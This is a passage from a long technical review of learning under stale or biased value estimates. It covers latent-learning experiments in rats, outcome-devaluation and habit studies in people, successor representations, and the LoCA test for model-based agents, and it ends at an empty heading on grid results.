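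Public ratings can reproduce the original bias instead of correcting it. If customers avoid products with poor reviews, those products get few new reviews to offset early ones that were unfairly poor. Le Mens, Kovacs and colleagues (2023) call this a collective hot stove effect. They tested their model in an online experiment and on more than 160 million ratings from Amazon, Yelp, Goodreads and Weedmaps. A diner who had an unusually bad meal at a restaurant may therefore check its ratings before returning and find that they are also too low, because other customers had unlucky visits.

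Forced sampling reduces the bias without outside information. In the two-sample case, making every learner draw twice removes it completely. Exploration rules in algorithms, such as epsilon-greedy choice, do something similar by sometimes picking options at random. The drawback is that the learner also has to go back to options that really are bad.

An optimistic starting value is enough to make the learner keep trying an option after a poor first draw. If the learner starts with an estimate of 2 and treats it as one earlier observation, it drops the option after the first draw only if that draw is below −2, which happens about 2 per cent of the time instead of 50. The starting value makes early estimates too high, but further sampling corrects these errors. However, each new draw reduces the starting value's weight, so after many draws it does little to make the learner check an option again.

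Sometimes it is better to leave the estimate uncorrected, because the learner will have too few later choices to benefit from correcting it. A tourist who leaves town tomorrow is right not to retry a bad restaurant, though someone who lives next door may be wrong not to. Suppose the Bayesian learner from earlier has an alternative with a certain reward of 0, and its first draw from the uncertain option is −1. Its estimate is now −0.5, so another try means an expected loss of 0.5. But that try might reveal that the option is worth choosing after all, and this chance adds about 0.022 to the expected reward of each later choice. If the learner allows itself only one more try, it needs about 23 later choices to make up the loss. After a first draw of −3, it would need more than 100,000.

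Even a good learner may therefore keep underestimating an option, because avoiding it can be the right choice given what the learner knows and how many choices it has left.

### When an avoided option improves

An estimate that is too low because of bad luck differs from a stale value in that it was never right. Extra samples at any time would have improved it, whereas only samples from after the change help correct a stale value.

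The two errors add up when an avoided option improves. Suppose the option in the two-sample case has a true mean of 0 when the learners take their first draw, and its mean then rises to 1. Half the learners dropped the option after an unlucky first draw, and their estimates still average −0.80. Those estimates are now too low by 1.80, of which 0.80 comes from the unlucky draw and 1 from the change. The other half had better first draws and are still sampling the option, so they will notice the improvement.

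An accurate estimate can have the same result, as it did when the greedy agent in the maze never went back to the right-hand corridor.

Konstantinidis and colleagues tested this situation in two other versions of their task. In one, the risky button's chance of paying 500 rose from 1 per cent on the first trial to 100 per cent on the last. In the other, it fell from 100 per cent to 1 per cent. The better choice changed halfway through in both. The table gives the share of second-half choices that went to the newly better button.

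| | Own outcome only | Both outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Risky button gets worse | 67% | 64% |
| Risky button gets better | 44% | 52% |

People adapted much better when the risky button got worse than when it got better. Seeing the outcomes of both buttons helped when the risky one improved, and cut the gap between the two versions from 23 points to 12, so missing information seems to explain about half of the gap. Even with full feedback, people chose an improving risky button more than half the time only after trial 75, about 25 trials after it had become the better choice.

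Konstantinidis and colleagues conclude that improvement is harder to detect than decline, even with full feedback. But a general preference for the safe button could produce similar results. It would raise second-half scores when the risky button had got worse, because the safe one was then the right choice, and lower them when the risky button had got better. When the odds never changed, people with full feedback chose the safe button 56 per cent of the time and the risky one 44 per cent, also a 12-point gap. With partial feedback the gap was 24 points, close to the 23 in the table. The match is rough, because the figures for unchanged odds cover all 100 trials, but it leaves open whether people with full feedback really have more trouble detecting improvement than decline.

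Konstantinidis and colleagues fitted three models of learning and memory to each person's choices. In all three, people who gave more weight to recent outcomes adapted better in both directions, and this was the clearest difference between those who adapted and those who didn't. With partial feedback, though, people have recent outcomes for the risky button only if they have kept pressing it.

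## Latent learning: knowledge gained before there is a reward

People who never pressed the risky button couldn't know that it had improved. A learner may instead have visited a place many times while it held no reward. If food then appears there, a learner that stored only values gets no help from those visits, because every value it stored was zero. A learner that remembered where each turn led can correct its choices everywhere after learning about the food just once. Psychologists call this latent learning, which doesn't show in behaviour until a reward or a new task makes it useful.

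### Rats that found no food for ten days

Hugh Blodgett published the first experiment in 1929. His hungry rats ran once a day through a maze with six junctions, each with one dead-end arm. One group found food at the end every day, another only from the third day, and another only from the seventh. The rats in the last two groups improved little while the maze held no food. On the day after their first meal there, their errors fell steeply.

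Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik repeated the experiment in 1930 with a maze of 14 junctions. One group of rats found food on every run, another never did, and a third found none until day 11 and then found it every day. If learning required reward, the never-fed rats should have stayed at the same poor level throughout. The late-fed rats should have started learning on day 11 and then improved as slowly as the always-fed rats had in their first few days (Ormrod, 2007, *Studying Cognitive Phenomena with Behaviorist Techniques*).

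Instead, the late-fed rats caught up overnight. Each rat had one run a day, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, so the late-fed rats had found food in the maze only once before their run on day 12, when they did as well as the rats that had found food every day. In Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, a textbook graph of the daily errors, they made slightly fewer errors than the always-fed rats over the last seven days. The never-fed rats improved a little over the 17 days.

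### What cached values would predict

Suppose a Q-learning agent runs the same maze, starting with all its stored values at 0. The values stay at 0 during the ten days without food, and the first food, on day 11, raises only the value of the correct turn at the last junction.

If the agent guesses wherever its values are equal, and makes at most one wrong turn per junction, it averages 7 errors a run before the food appears. On day 12 it should average 6.5, and it would need 14 runs with food to learn the correct turn at the first junction.

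A model-based learner could record where each turn leads during the ten days, then work out the whole route after finding the food once. An agent with a replay buffer could improve as quickly by replaying its records backwards from the food before its next run. The rats' sudden improvement is therefore evidence that they stored more than values, but it doesn't show whether they planned at each junction or updated their values between runs.

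Eligibility traces are another possible solution, since they credit the whole path at once, but that includes the wrong turns. Suppose a rat enters a dead end, comes back and then takes the correct turn. With λ and the discount factor both at 0.9, the wrong turn gets 0.81², or 66 per cent, of the credit that the correct turn gets. If the rat entered the dead end twice, the two shares would add up to 109 per cent, and the agent would prefer the dead end. Credit also shrinks with distance from the reward. Even on a run with no wrong turns, the turn at the first junction gets only 0.81¹³, or about 6 per cent, of the credit that the last one gets.

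Wrong turns alone don't rule out eligibility traces. A rat that entered each dead end at most once would still credit every correct turn slightly more than the wrong one, and a slight difference is enough for a greedy learner. The always-fed rats provide better evidence against traces, because their errors fell gradually when they should have dropped sharply on day 2 if one fed run were enough to learn the whole route. The late-fed rats must have gained something during their ten days without food that the always-fed rats lacked on their second run.

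What the rats gained from the unfed runs could include calm. A rat new to a maze may be frightened or distracted, and a rat used to it may learn more from its first meal. But a rat can't know which way to turn just from being used to the maze, so it would still have to learn almost the whole route from a single fed run.

### The behaviourists' replies

In the first half of the 20th century, most psychologists explained learning as connections between stimuli and responses. In this view, practice strengthens the connection between the sight of a junction and a turn. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (2013) describes an analogy from that period, a telephone switchboard connecting incoming calls to outgoing lines. In many versions of the theory, reward strengthened the connection. Tolman argued that rats learn what leads to what, and that reward affects whether they use this knowledge.

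Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks published between 1948 and 2004 and found several persistent errors in how they describe Tolman's latent learning experiments. These included the claims that the experiments prove beyond doubt that learning needs no reward, that behavioural theories couldn't explain the results, and that a mental map is the only explanation.

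The unrewarded rats may still have received some reward. They improved somewhat, so something may have been strengthening their correct turns. The experimenters took each rat out of the maze when it reached the end, and getting out may itself be rewarding. In reinforcement learning terms, the rats could have cached small values that already favoured the correct turns. In ten days, one-step updates would carry such a reward back over only ten of the 14 junctions, but eligibility traces could carry it back over all of them.

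This reply has to explain why the rats kept making errors if their values were already right. Clark Hull, the leading stimulus-response theorist, proposed in his later work that the size of an expected reward multiplies the strength of habits. A simple model of choice shows how much this could explain. Suppose the probability of a correct turn is

1 / (1 + e^(−md))

where d is the cached advantage of the correct turn and m is the strength of the rat's motivation. With md at 0.5, the rat turns correctly 62 per cent of the time and makes 5.3 errors over 14 junctions. If food makes m four times as large, it turns correctly 88 per cent of the time and makes 1.7 errors. The errors drop overnight at every junction, although the rat has learned nothing new about the route and has no map of it.

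Hull also had to explain how food at the end of a maze could affect a rat at the start. He proposed the fractional anticipatory goal response, a small part of the reaction to food, such as licking, that the rat comes to make before it reaches the food. *Clark Hull*, a teaching page from the University of Texas at El Paso, presents this as a stimulus-response explanation of how a rat learns that turning right leads to a reward. Kenneth Spence developed the idea further. In his version, as McGraw Hill summarises it, cues present at the time of reward come to produce the anticipatory response, and the internal state that follows increases motivation. If the junctions look enough like the place where the rat ate, one meal might strengthen its motivation throughout the maze.

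A general boost to motivation can't explain every version of the experiment. In one, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze that contained food in one place and water in another. When the experimenters later made them hungry or thirsty, the rats headed for the place that had what they needed. A general boost would have strengthened the habit of going to either place equally. Hull and Spence could reply that the sight of food had produced a faint eating response, which the rats then associated with the path to the food. But a food-specific response on that path would guide the rats much as an expectation of finding food there would.

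Other versions of the experiment did not show latent learning. In 1946 Spence and Ronald Lippitt trained thirsty rats in a maze with water on one side and food on the other. When they later made the rats hungry instead, the rats still went to the water side. Tolman explained this by arguing that strong motivation narrows what an animal learns. Donald Thistlethwaite surveyed the experiments in 1951, sorted them into four designs and concluded that latent learning was real, although results differed between designs and laboratories.

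The evidence for a cognitive map is weaker. In 1946 Tolman and two colleagues blocked a path that rats had learned to take to food and offered them 18 new ones. According to Ormrod, the rats most often chose one that led roughly straight towards the food, and few chose the paths next to the blocked one. But Kim points out in *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* that several later studies failed to reproduce this result, and argues that behaviourist theory may explain it better.

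A rat could find its way through Tolman and Honzik's maze without a map, using only a list of which junction follows each turn and no record of distances or directions. A successor representation, a stored estimate of how often each place leads to each other place, would also be enough. The rats very probably stored something about the maze before they had much reason to use it, but the experiment provides little evidence of how they stored it.

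### Agents that pass an object without learning the way to it

*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) adapts these experiments for neural networks. Each maze is a grid of small rooms joined by doors and contains 20 objects. The agent sees only the 5 by 5 squares around it and receives the name of an object to find. In training, the agent had to find only 15 of the objects in each maze, though it often passed the other five. These five differed from maze to maze, so the agent could practise finding every kind of object in some maze.

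They trained two kinds of agent. One learned by reinforcement learning in 3,072 mazes of 7 by 7 rooms, and some mazes came up far more often than others. In each episode, it had to find five targets in a row. The other learned by copying the best routes in 100 mazes of 5 by 5 rooms. Both also had to reproduce their own observations during training, so they couldn't ignore the objects they passed.

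Both kinds of agent found the 15 practised objects much more reliably than the five held-out ones, even from starting points they hadn't used in training. They found some of the held-out objects, but an agent can do that by wandering around the maze. Like Spence and Lippitt's thirsty rats, the agents had seen where something was while looking for something else, and later made little use of what they had seen.

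These agents don't have stale values for the held-out objects, because they never had accurate ones. Training adjusted the network to choose good moves towards the current target. When an agent passed a red sphere on the way to a blue pyramid, training did little to make the network store a route to the sphere. The agent's experience contained the information, but no update used it to improve the agent's choices in the later task.

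Lampinen and colleagues then gave the agents records of relevant past episodes to use while they acted. This significantly improved performance on the held-out objects for both kinds of agent, but they still did far worse on those objects than on the practised ones. The researchers chose the records for the agents, a set-up they call oracle retrieval, whereas a practical memory system would have to find them itself. For the copying agent, the researchers supplied only episodes from the same maze that included the target object and began at or near the agent's current position.

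The benefit of retrieval also depended on how the agent was trained. When the reinforcement learning agent had only one target per episode, it never needed to use what it had seen earlier in the episode, and retrieval no longer gave it good results on the held-out objects. It also did not do well on them when it trained in 100 mazes instead of 3,072.

The failure is clearer in the team's experiments with text, where a model can't succeed by wandering. They trained a language model on 20,000 invented facts of the form "X contains Y". They also trained it on the reverse of 19,800 of them, such as "Y is a subset of X", but withheld the other 200 reversals. The model could recall those 200 facts in their original direction, and it could reverse a fact that was in its context. Without the original fact in its context, it scored close to zero on the 200 missing reversals. With oracle retrieval,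 it answered them very well. But if its training included no documents that stated a fact in both directions, retrieval raised its score to only about 12 per cent.

Experience replay uses the old record to adjust the network in advance, so someone has to decide which future goals to prepare for. With retrieval, the agent can wait until it has a goal before using the record, but it then has to find the right memory in time. Lampinen and colleagues expect the two approaches to complement each other.

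### Language models trained without scores

Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, report that language models do show latent learning. They adapted a common training method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each maths question, the model writes several answers, four in this case, and a program rewards the correct ones. Each answer then gets an advantage, a number that determines how strongly training makes it more or less likely:

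advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation

If one answer in four is correct, the correct one gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one gets about −0.6. In the unrewarded phase, Xiong and colleagues set the advantage to 1 for every answer, so the model trains on its own answers without any information about which are correct. Limits on each update keep the model close to its starting point.

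They compared the unrewarded phase alone, ordinary rewarded training, and the unrewarded phase followed by rewarded training. The table gives each model's best average score, in per cent, across six sets of maths problems.

| Model | Start | Unrewarded only | Rewarded only | Unrewarded, then rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 7.8 | 12.1 | 22.2 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3B | 17.8 | 25.8 | 39.1 | 39.5 |
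| Llama 8B | 9.4 | 22.3 | 40.6 | 41.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.5 | 30.9 | 32.4 | 35.5 |
| Qwen 3B | 40.1 | 42.8 | 43.8 | 45.5 |
| Qwen 7B | 49.0 | 52.0 | 54.8 | 55.6 |

All six models improved by 2.4 to 12.9 points without rewards. Starting with the unrewarded phase also raised the final score in every case, but by only 1.4 points on average. The largest gain, 3.1 points for Qwen 1.5B, came mostly from two small competition tests, on which the model answered five more questions correctly. Each phase was set to 500 steps, and Xiong and colleagues don't say whether the models trained only with rewards got the same total number of steps. If those models got fewer, the extra training could explain the difference.

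Results were more mixed on a second group of tasks, which involved operating computer and phone screens. After the unrewarded phase, a 3B Qwen model chose the right type of action 67 per cent of the time on one test of multi-step phone tasks, up from 38 per cent. A 7B model's score rose only from 56 to 58 per cent on the same test and fell slightly on several others.

Surprisingly, a model can improve by training on its own unmarked answers. Xiong and colleagues offer a proof that the unrewarded phase can't make the model worse on average. But the proof assumes that, wherever the model has moved away from its starting point, it has moved most towards the better tokens (words or pieces of words), which is close to assuming the result. Before the model has moved at all, their formula leaves it unchanged.

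Another possible cause is that the training formula divides each answer's push by its length. Without this division, equal pushes on every answer would cancel out on average, because the answers' probabilities have to add up to 1. With it, a token in a 100-token answer gets ten times the push of a token in a 1,000-token answer, which at the first update works like a small reward for brevity. Shorter answers could help a model that tends to ramble or run out of space, but Xiong and colleagues don't report answer lengths, so this is a guess.

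Some of the gain probably comes from better use of existing skills. Llama 8B started at 23 per cent on school-level word problems, about half the score of the smaller Llama 3B, and reached 64 per cent without being told whether any answer was right. It more likely learned to finish its answers, or to put them in a form the marking program accepted, than learned that much arithmetic from its own unmarked work.

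This is quite far from what Tolman tested. His rats got new information during the unrewarded phase because they could find out which turns were dead ends, but a language model answering maths questions gets no feedback, not even an error message. The models' scores also rose during the unrewarded phase, while the rats' errors hardly fell until food appeared. Psychologists called the rats' learning latent because of this delay.

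The two papers can both be right because they studied different abilities. Xiong and colleagues found that training without scores can improve a model's performance on a task it can already partly do. Lampinen and colleagues found that networks struggle to use a fact learned during one task for a different one. A model could get better at maths by training on unmarked questions and still, after training on the statement that Plato taught Aristotle, fail to say who taught Aristotle.

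In a closer equivalent of Tolman and Honzik's experiment, a language model would explore an unfamiliar environment, such as a new set of linked files, with no task to perform. The experimenters would then reward it once for reaching a particular file and test it from many starting points. A second model would get the same single reward without having explored. If the first model did much better, it would have learned something about the files before it received any reward.

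## Revaluation tests in animals and people

A revaluation test changes an outcome that the learner already works for, whereas a latent learning experiment adds a reward where there was none. The learner first practises a choice until it reliably picks the better option. The experimenter then changes what the outcome is worth, or what leads to it, in a setting where the learner can't make that choice. Finally, the learner faces the original choice again, without finding out what it now leads to. The maze agent that started every run in L3 failed a test of this kind. It learned that the exit there now gave a reward of 1 but still went left from S.

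The last step leaves out feedback because feedback would correct the cached value. Suppose a rat has learned to press a lever for a food that it has since come to dislike. If each press still delivered the food, even a purely model-free rat would soon press less. Experimenters therefore leave the lever in place but stop delivering the food, which psychologists call extinction. Every rat then presses less over time, because pressing no longer produces food. With a step size of 0.1, a cached value of 1 falls to 0.35 after ten presses without food, whether or not the rat still likes the food, so the test compares rats that dislike the food with rats that still want it.

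### Rats that no longer want the food

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and also gave them a second food that didn't depend on pressing. They then gave one group an aversion to the earned food and a control group an aversion to the free food. According to Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, the earned food was sucrose pellets, and the aversion came from lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. Both groups had been ill and had acquired an aversion, so illness alone couldn't explain any difference in their behavior.

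In the extinction test, the rats that disliked the earned food pressed less than the control group. A second experiment, which alternated the two foods within each session instead of giving them on separate days, had the same result. When the lever delivered food again, the rats' behaviour confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. Purely model-free rats would have pressed equally often in both groups, because illness had never followed a press. These rats must have stored something about what pressing produced.

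In 1982 Adams rewarded one group of rats with food for 100 presses and another for 500. After devaluation, the rats with 100 rewarded presses pressed less, but those with 500 pressed as much as similarly trained rats that still liked the food. Psychologists call behaviour goal-directed if it changes with the current worth of its outcome, and a habit if it doesn't. A cached value would explain the habit, since the rats learned a high value for pressing while they liked the food and no later press had lowered it. In Daw, Niv and Dayan's theory of two systems in the brain, the system with the less uncertain estimates controls behaviour. Practice makes cached values more reliable, which may explain why the amount of training matters.

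Long training doesn't always make animals insensitive to devaluation. Kosaki and Dickinson (2010) trained rats extensively, either on one lever with a second food delivered free, or on two levers that produced different foods. Both groups received about the same amount of each food, but only the rats with two levers still responded to devaluation. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* (2022), rats that had worked for alcohol in at least 100 sessions still pressed less for it if they had just had some.

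*Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1* (2013) shows how feedback affects rats' lever pressing after their food is devalued. The rats visited the food tray less, so the aversion had worked, but they pressed the lever as often as before. Once pressing delivered the food again, rats given saline instead of a drug pressed less. Rats given eticlopride, which blocks one type of dopamine receptor, kept pressing at the normal rate even though they were getting food they disliked. Correction by feedback may therefore depend on dopamine.

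### Rats that haven't tasted the food since

A rat can know what a lever produces and still press it for food that would now disgust it, because its stored value for the food may be out of date. Balleine and Dickinson tested this in 1991 by making thirsty rats ill once, straight after a session of pressing for sucrose. Only the rats that tasted sucrose again before the test pressed less. The others behaved like agents with a stale model, in that they may have known that pressing led to sucrose but hadn't yet found out that they disliked it.

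In Robert Rescorla's 1992 and 1994 experiments, by contrast, rats that also fell ill only once cut back without tasting the food again. Balleine and colleagues suspected that the results differed because of how close the action was to the food. They trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pressing a lever and then pulling a chain, to get sucrose. Eight rats received lithium chloride immediately afterwards. The other eight received it six hours later, a delay at which earlier experiments had found no devaluation.

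In the next day's extinction test, the rats that had fallen ill immediately performed the second action less than the others did, but the first action just as often. In another experiment, tasting the sucrose again reduced the first action but did not affect the second. This resembles the maze, where the change for the worse affected the last room first, but Balleine and colleagues attribute the rats' behavior to two separate processes. In their account, actions close to the food respond directly to anything associated with the food, while earlier actions depend on the animal's own experience of how good it is.

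### The dispute over inducing habits in people

In 2009 Tricomi and colleagues reported that long training produces habits in people too. Their 31 participants pressed keys to earn two snacks, for either one day or three, and then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. The one-day group then pressed less for that snack, while the three-day group was less sensitive to its loss of value.

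De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, tried five times to produce habits by extending training and failed each time. Two of the attempts used Tricomi's task. In another, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. Some had two practice trials with each signal and others had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that it was safe. If the extra practice had formed a habit, the students who had it would have kept pressing the pedal for the safe wrist, but longer training did not lead to stronger habits.

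Two other teams, led by Pool and by Gera, repeated Tricomi's experiment and found no effect of extra training either. Most people in both groups failed to cut back after eating their fill. Both teams concluded that one day of training had been enough to form a habit, so two more days could add little.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) offer a simpler explanation in *The evaluation of devaluation*: many participants still wanted the snack. Nobody had to eat it during the test, so they could earn some for later. To remove this incentive, the researchers used money instead. They trained 107 students for one day or three, then made one of the two outcomes cost money instead of paying it. The amount of training again made no difference, but most people adjusted their choices. Habit-like responding was more common among those for whom the devaluation had worked less well, including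 people who had misunderstood the instructions. The researchers found the same link when they reanalysed the data from Pool's and Gera's teams.

That result is a serious problem for the claim that habits form in a day, though longer training or a better test might still reveal them. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, also found no habits using a different test. It leaves the reward's value unchanged but reverses its link to the action, so that responding now prevents the reward.

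Some newer methods have succeeded. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) trained people in daily life through a phone app, and longer training made them less sensitive to devaluation. The most engaged users were more likely to stay goal-directed, even though they got more training and more rewards. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) reports inflexible responding after a single session of about an hour. But its first experiment excluded about half of the participants, and a later version excluded about 30 per cent. Nobody has yet compared the method with other habit tests or with people's everyday habits.

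People probably form habits but can override them when they have time to think. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues point to experiments in which participants showed habits when they had to respond very quickly, while the same participants made goal-directed choices when they had longer. A slow test may therefore miss a cached value that still exists. It may also seem to find one in a person who still wants the outcome, so the experimenter has to check that each participant has stopped wanting it, rather than rely on the group average.

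### The two-step task

A devaluation test usually gives one before-and-after comparison per learner. In *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*, Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011) designed a task that continually changes the value of outcomes, so each person provides about 200 comparisons.

On every trial, a person chooses between two symbols, A and B. Choosing A leads to a pink screen 70 per cent of the time and a blue one 30 per cent of the time, and B does the reverse. Each screen offers two more options, and each option's chance of paying out drifts slowly between 25 and 75 per cent, so the person has to keep learning. The links between the symbols and the screens never change.

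Trials with a rare transition distinguish model-free from model-based learners. Suppose the player picks A, lands on the blue screen and wins. A model-free learner credits A for the win and becomes more likely to choose it again. A model-based learner raises its estimate for the blue screen, say by 0.1. That adds 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 to the value of A and 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 to the value of B, so the learner becomes more likely to choose B. After a common transition, both learners tend to repeat a choice that won and drop one that lost.

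The 17 participants showed signs of both model-free and model-based learning. They were more likely to repeat their first choice after a win, as a model-free learner would be. But this effect depended on whether the transition had been common or rare, which would happen only in a learner that uses the links. The effect of winning was positive in 14 people, and the effect of the transition was positive in ten. When Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two kinds of learning to each person's choices, the median weights were 61 per cent model-free and 39 per cent model-based. The balance varies between studies. In *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* (2025), the model-based weight averaged 63 per cent.

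Low weights for planning may partly reflect poor incentives. *Conflict and competition between model-based and model-free control* (2022) points out that planning earned people little extra in the original task, and uses data from a newer version that rewards planning more. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (2019) considers the possibility that people also treat two choices as one unit, such as "A, then the left-hand option". Someone who repeats a whole winning sequence will choose A again after a rare transition and look model-free, even if they picked the sequence by planning.

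The phone-app experiment raises a more basic doubt about whether the model-free part of the two-step task measures the cached values behind habits. If it did, the people who relied on it most should have been the ones who ignored devaluation. In an exploratory analysis, model-free learning was instead associated with goal-directed behaviour, and model-based learning with neither goal-directed nor habitual behaviour. The two tests may therefore not measure the same thing, and a high model-free score in the two-step task is weak evidence that a person will act on stale values elsewhere.

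### Changing rewards and changing transitions

Choices that look model-based in the two-step task needn't come from step-by-step planning either. A learner could get the same results from a successor representation, which stores how often it expects to visit each state in future and keeps this apart from the rewards found there. For a starting state s and a later state s′, the stored number is

M(s, s′) = expected value of [visit now + γ × visit one step later + γ² × visit two steps later + …]

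where each "visit" is 1 if the learner is in s′ at that moment and 0 if it isn't. The value of s is then

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) × R(s′)

where R(s′) is the reward in s′ and the sum runs over all states. *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* (2017) credits this way of rewriting value to Peter Dayan.

In the two-corridor maze, the exits give rewards of 4 and 2, and γ is 0.9. Going left from S leads to L3 three steps later, so the learner stores 0.9³ = 0.729 expected visits to L3. Multiplying this by the reward of 4 gives 2.916, the same value as before. Going right gives 0.729 × 2 = 1.458.

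The experimenter can now make the right-hand corridor the better one in two ways. In reward revaluation, the experimenter swaps the rewards at the exits and lets the learner start only in L3 or R3. In transition revaluation, the experimenter leaves the rewards in place but switches the doors so that L2 leads to R3 and R2 leads to L3. The learner then starts only in L2 or R2. Either way, the correct values at S become 1.458 for left and 2.916 for right. The table gives the values each learner would use at S without replay.

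| Learner | Rewards swapped: left, right | Doors swapped: left, right |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free | 2.916, 1.458 (fails) | 2.916, 1.458 (fails) |
| Successor | 1.458, 2.916 (passes) | 2.916, 1.458 (fails) |
| Model-based | 1.458, 2.916 (passes) | 1.458, 2.916 (passes) |

The successor learner passes the first test because it multiplies its stored expected visits by the new rewards. In the second test, it corrects its expected visits from L2, but its entry for going left from S still predicts 0.729 visits to L3 and none to R3. That prediction is stale, like a cached value, and only new runs from S would correct it.

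### How people do on both tests

Momennejad and colleagues (2017) gave people both tests. In their first experiment, 58 participants each played 20 short games. In each game, they watched two sequences of three pictures, each ending in a reward, and rated which starting picture led to more reward. They then watched the sequences from the second picture onwards. The rewards had changed places in eight games, the links between the second and third pictures had changed in another eight, and nothing had changed in the other four. Finally, participants rated the starting pictures again.

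People's preferences moved towards the better starting picture after both kinds of change, whereas a model-free learner's ratings would have stayed the same in every game. The preferences moved further when the rewards had changed than when the links had, but the gap was modest, at about 0.4 standard deviations of the individual differences. By the same measure, the shift compared with unchanged games was 1.3 for rewards and 1.2 for links. A pure planner would have done equally well on both tests, while a pure successor learner would have failed completely when the links changed. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people combine a successor representation with some planning. People also answered more slowly after the links had changed, perhaps because they were using slower calculations to correct an outdated prediction.

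Links may be harder to learn than rewards, which would make even a pure planner do worse when links change. A second experiment tested this with a game about moving through castle rooms. It included a third kind of change, policy revaluation, in which a reward changes and alters the best choice partway along the route. Suppose a middle room leads to two boxes, and the learner has always picked the fuller one, so its successor representation at the entrance predicts visits to that box. If the other box becomes much fuller, the learner will choose it on reaching the middle room, but at the entrance it will still expect to end up at the old one. A planner that learns slowly about links should have no trouble here, because only a reward has changed.

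Of the 115 participants, 88 learned all the games well enough to be included in the analysis. The odds that they switched to the better first move were 2.2 times as high after reward revaluation as after transition revaluation, and 1.9 times as high as after policy revaluation. They did about equally well after transition and policy revaluation, as a successor learner with some help from planning would. This is evidence against slow learning of links as the whole explanation, but the question is still open. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (2026) ran all three tests with 130 low-risk drinkers and compared their choices with those of simulated learners, including a planner that learns about rewards three times as fast as about links.

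It is also unclear how people would acquire successor representations. Researchers often assume that people build them one step at a time, as Q-learning builds its values, but *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* describes the process as still unknown.

### Replay before the test

A model-free agent can also pass these tests by using replay to correct its values at S before it returns there. As with Tolman and Honzik's rats, the final choice alone doesn't show whether the learner planned when it chose or updated its cached values beforehand. Replay could also repair part of a successor representation, which might explain why people did fairly well even when the links had changed.

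Some evidence suggests that in people the model-free system makes the choices, while the model-based system trains it by replaying and simulating experience. In four experiments that combined a revaluation test with a demanding second task, people's choices fitted this arrangement better than a competition between the two systems. Brain scans from the two-step task also suggest that the systems share information. Activity in the ventral striatum, a region that researchers had linked to model-free learning, also reflected model-based predictions, and did so more strongly in people who planned more. Daw and colleagues suggested that the brain might use a planner's predictions to train cached values, which it could later use without planning again.

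The slower answers in Momennejad's first experiment suggest that replay hadn't corrected all the cached values before the test. If it had, people could have looked up a corrected value equally fast whatever had changed. But people might also have answered slowly because they were unsure which picture was better, so timing alone can't show whether replay had finished. Experimenters can learn more by keeping people busy between the change and the test, when replay would otherwise have time to correct the values.

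## The Local Change Adaptation test and MuZero's result

In 2020, Van Seijen and colleagues adapted the revaluation test to artificial agents in their Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test. They froze everything an agent had learned and then watched how it behaved. This stopped the agent from replaying old experience between the change and the test, which experimenters can't prevent in people. The researchers judged agents by behaviour alone, because an agent can contain a learned model and still make little use of it.

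### Why fast learning doesn't reveal a model

Researchers had usually judged model-based agents by sample efficiency, which is how little experience an agent needs to master a single task. Planning with a model can improve sample efficiency, but so can better exploration, eligibility traces, or a network that picks out the relevant parts of a screen. A model-free agent with these advantages may learn faster than a planner without them.

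Agents that learn equally fast can also differ greatly in how they handle a change. Wan and colleagues compared three learners in their grid, where a quarter of all moves went in a random direction. All three learned a model, made one planning update per step, and mastered the first task at about the same speed. When the reward at one exit fell, only the learner that updated a randomly chosen state at each step changed its route across the whole grid. One of the other two was the learner that paced back and forth because it updated only its current state, and the other used a model that predicted two steps at a time.

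### Two tasks and three phases

LoCA uses two tasks, A and B, with the same rewards as the maze's two exits. The episode ends when the agent reaches either of two terminals, T1 and T2, at opposite ends of the environment. Reaching T1 gives a reward of 4 in task A and 1 in task B. Reaching T2 gives 2 in both tasks, and every other step gives 0.

The change affects a single place but reverses the best action almost everywhere. The grid has 25 by 4 squares, and the discount factor γ is 0.97. Because 0.97²² is just above one half, an agent in task A does better to walk up to 22 extra steps to reach T1, which gives twice the reward of T2. In task B, T2 gives twice the reward of T1, so the agent does better to walk up to 22 extra steps to reach T2.

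A one-way passage surrounds T1. An agent that starts inside it can't get out and sees nothing of the rest of the environment before the episode ends. The experiment has three phases:

1. The agent trains on task A, with access to the whole environment, until its values and its model stop changing.
2. The reward at T1 drops to 1, and the agent trains only inside the one-way passage.
3. The agent trains on task B with access to the whole environment again.

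Nothing tells the agent that the reward has changed. During phase 3, the experimenters pause learning at regular intervals and run test episodes that start roughly midway between the terminals. The top-terminal fraction, f, is the share of these episodes in which the agent reaches T2 within a time limit. In the grid there were ten test episodes each time, with a limit of 40 steps. The LoCA regret adds up the failures:

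regret = Σ (1 − fᵢ) × Δ

Here fᵢ is the fraction in the i-th test and Δ is the number of training steps between tests. If the experimenters test every 500 steps and get fractions of 0, 0.4, 0.9 and then 1 in every later test, the regret is (1 + 0.6 + 0.1) × 500 = 850 steps. An agent that has already worked out the consequences of the change in phase 2 has a fraction of 1 from the first test, so its regret is 0.

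### Results in the grid

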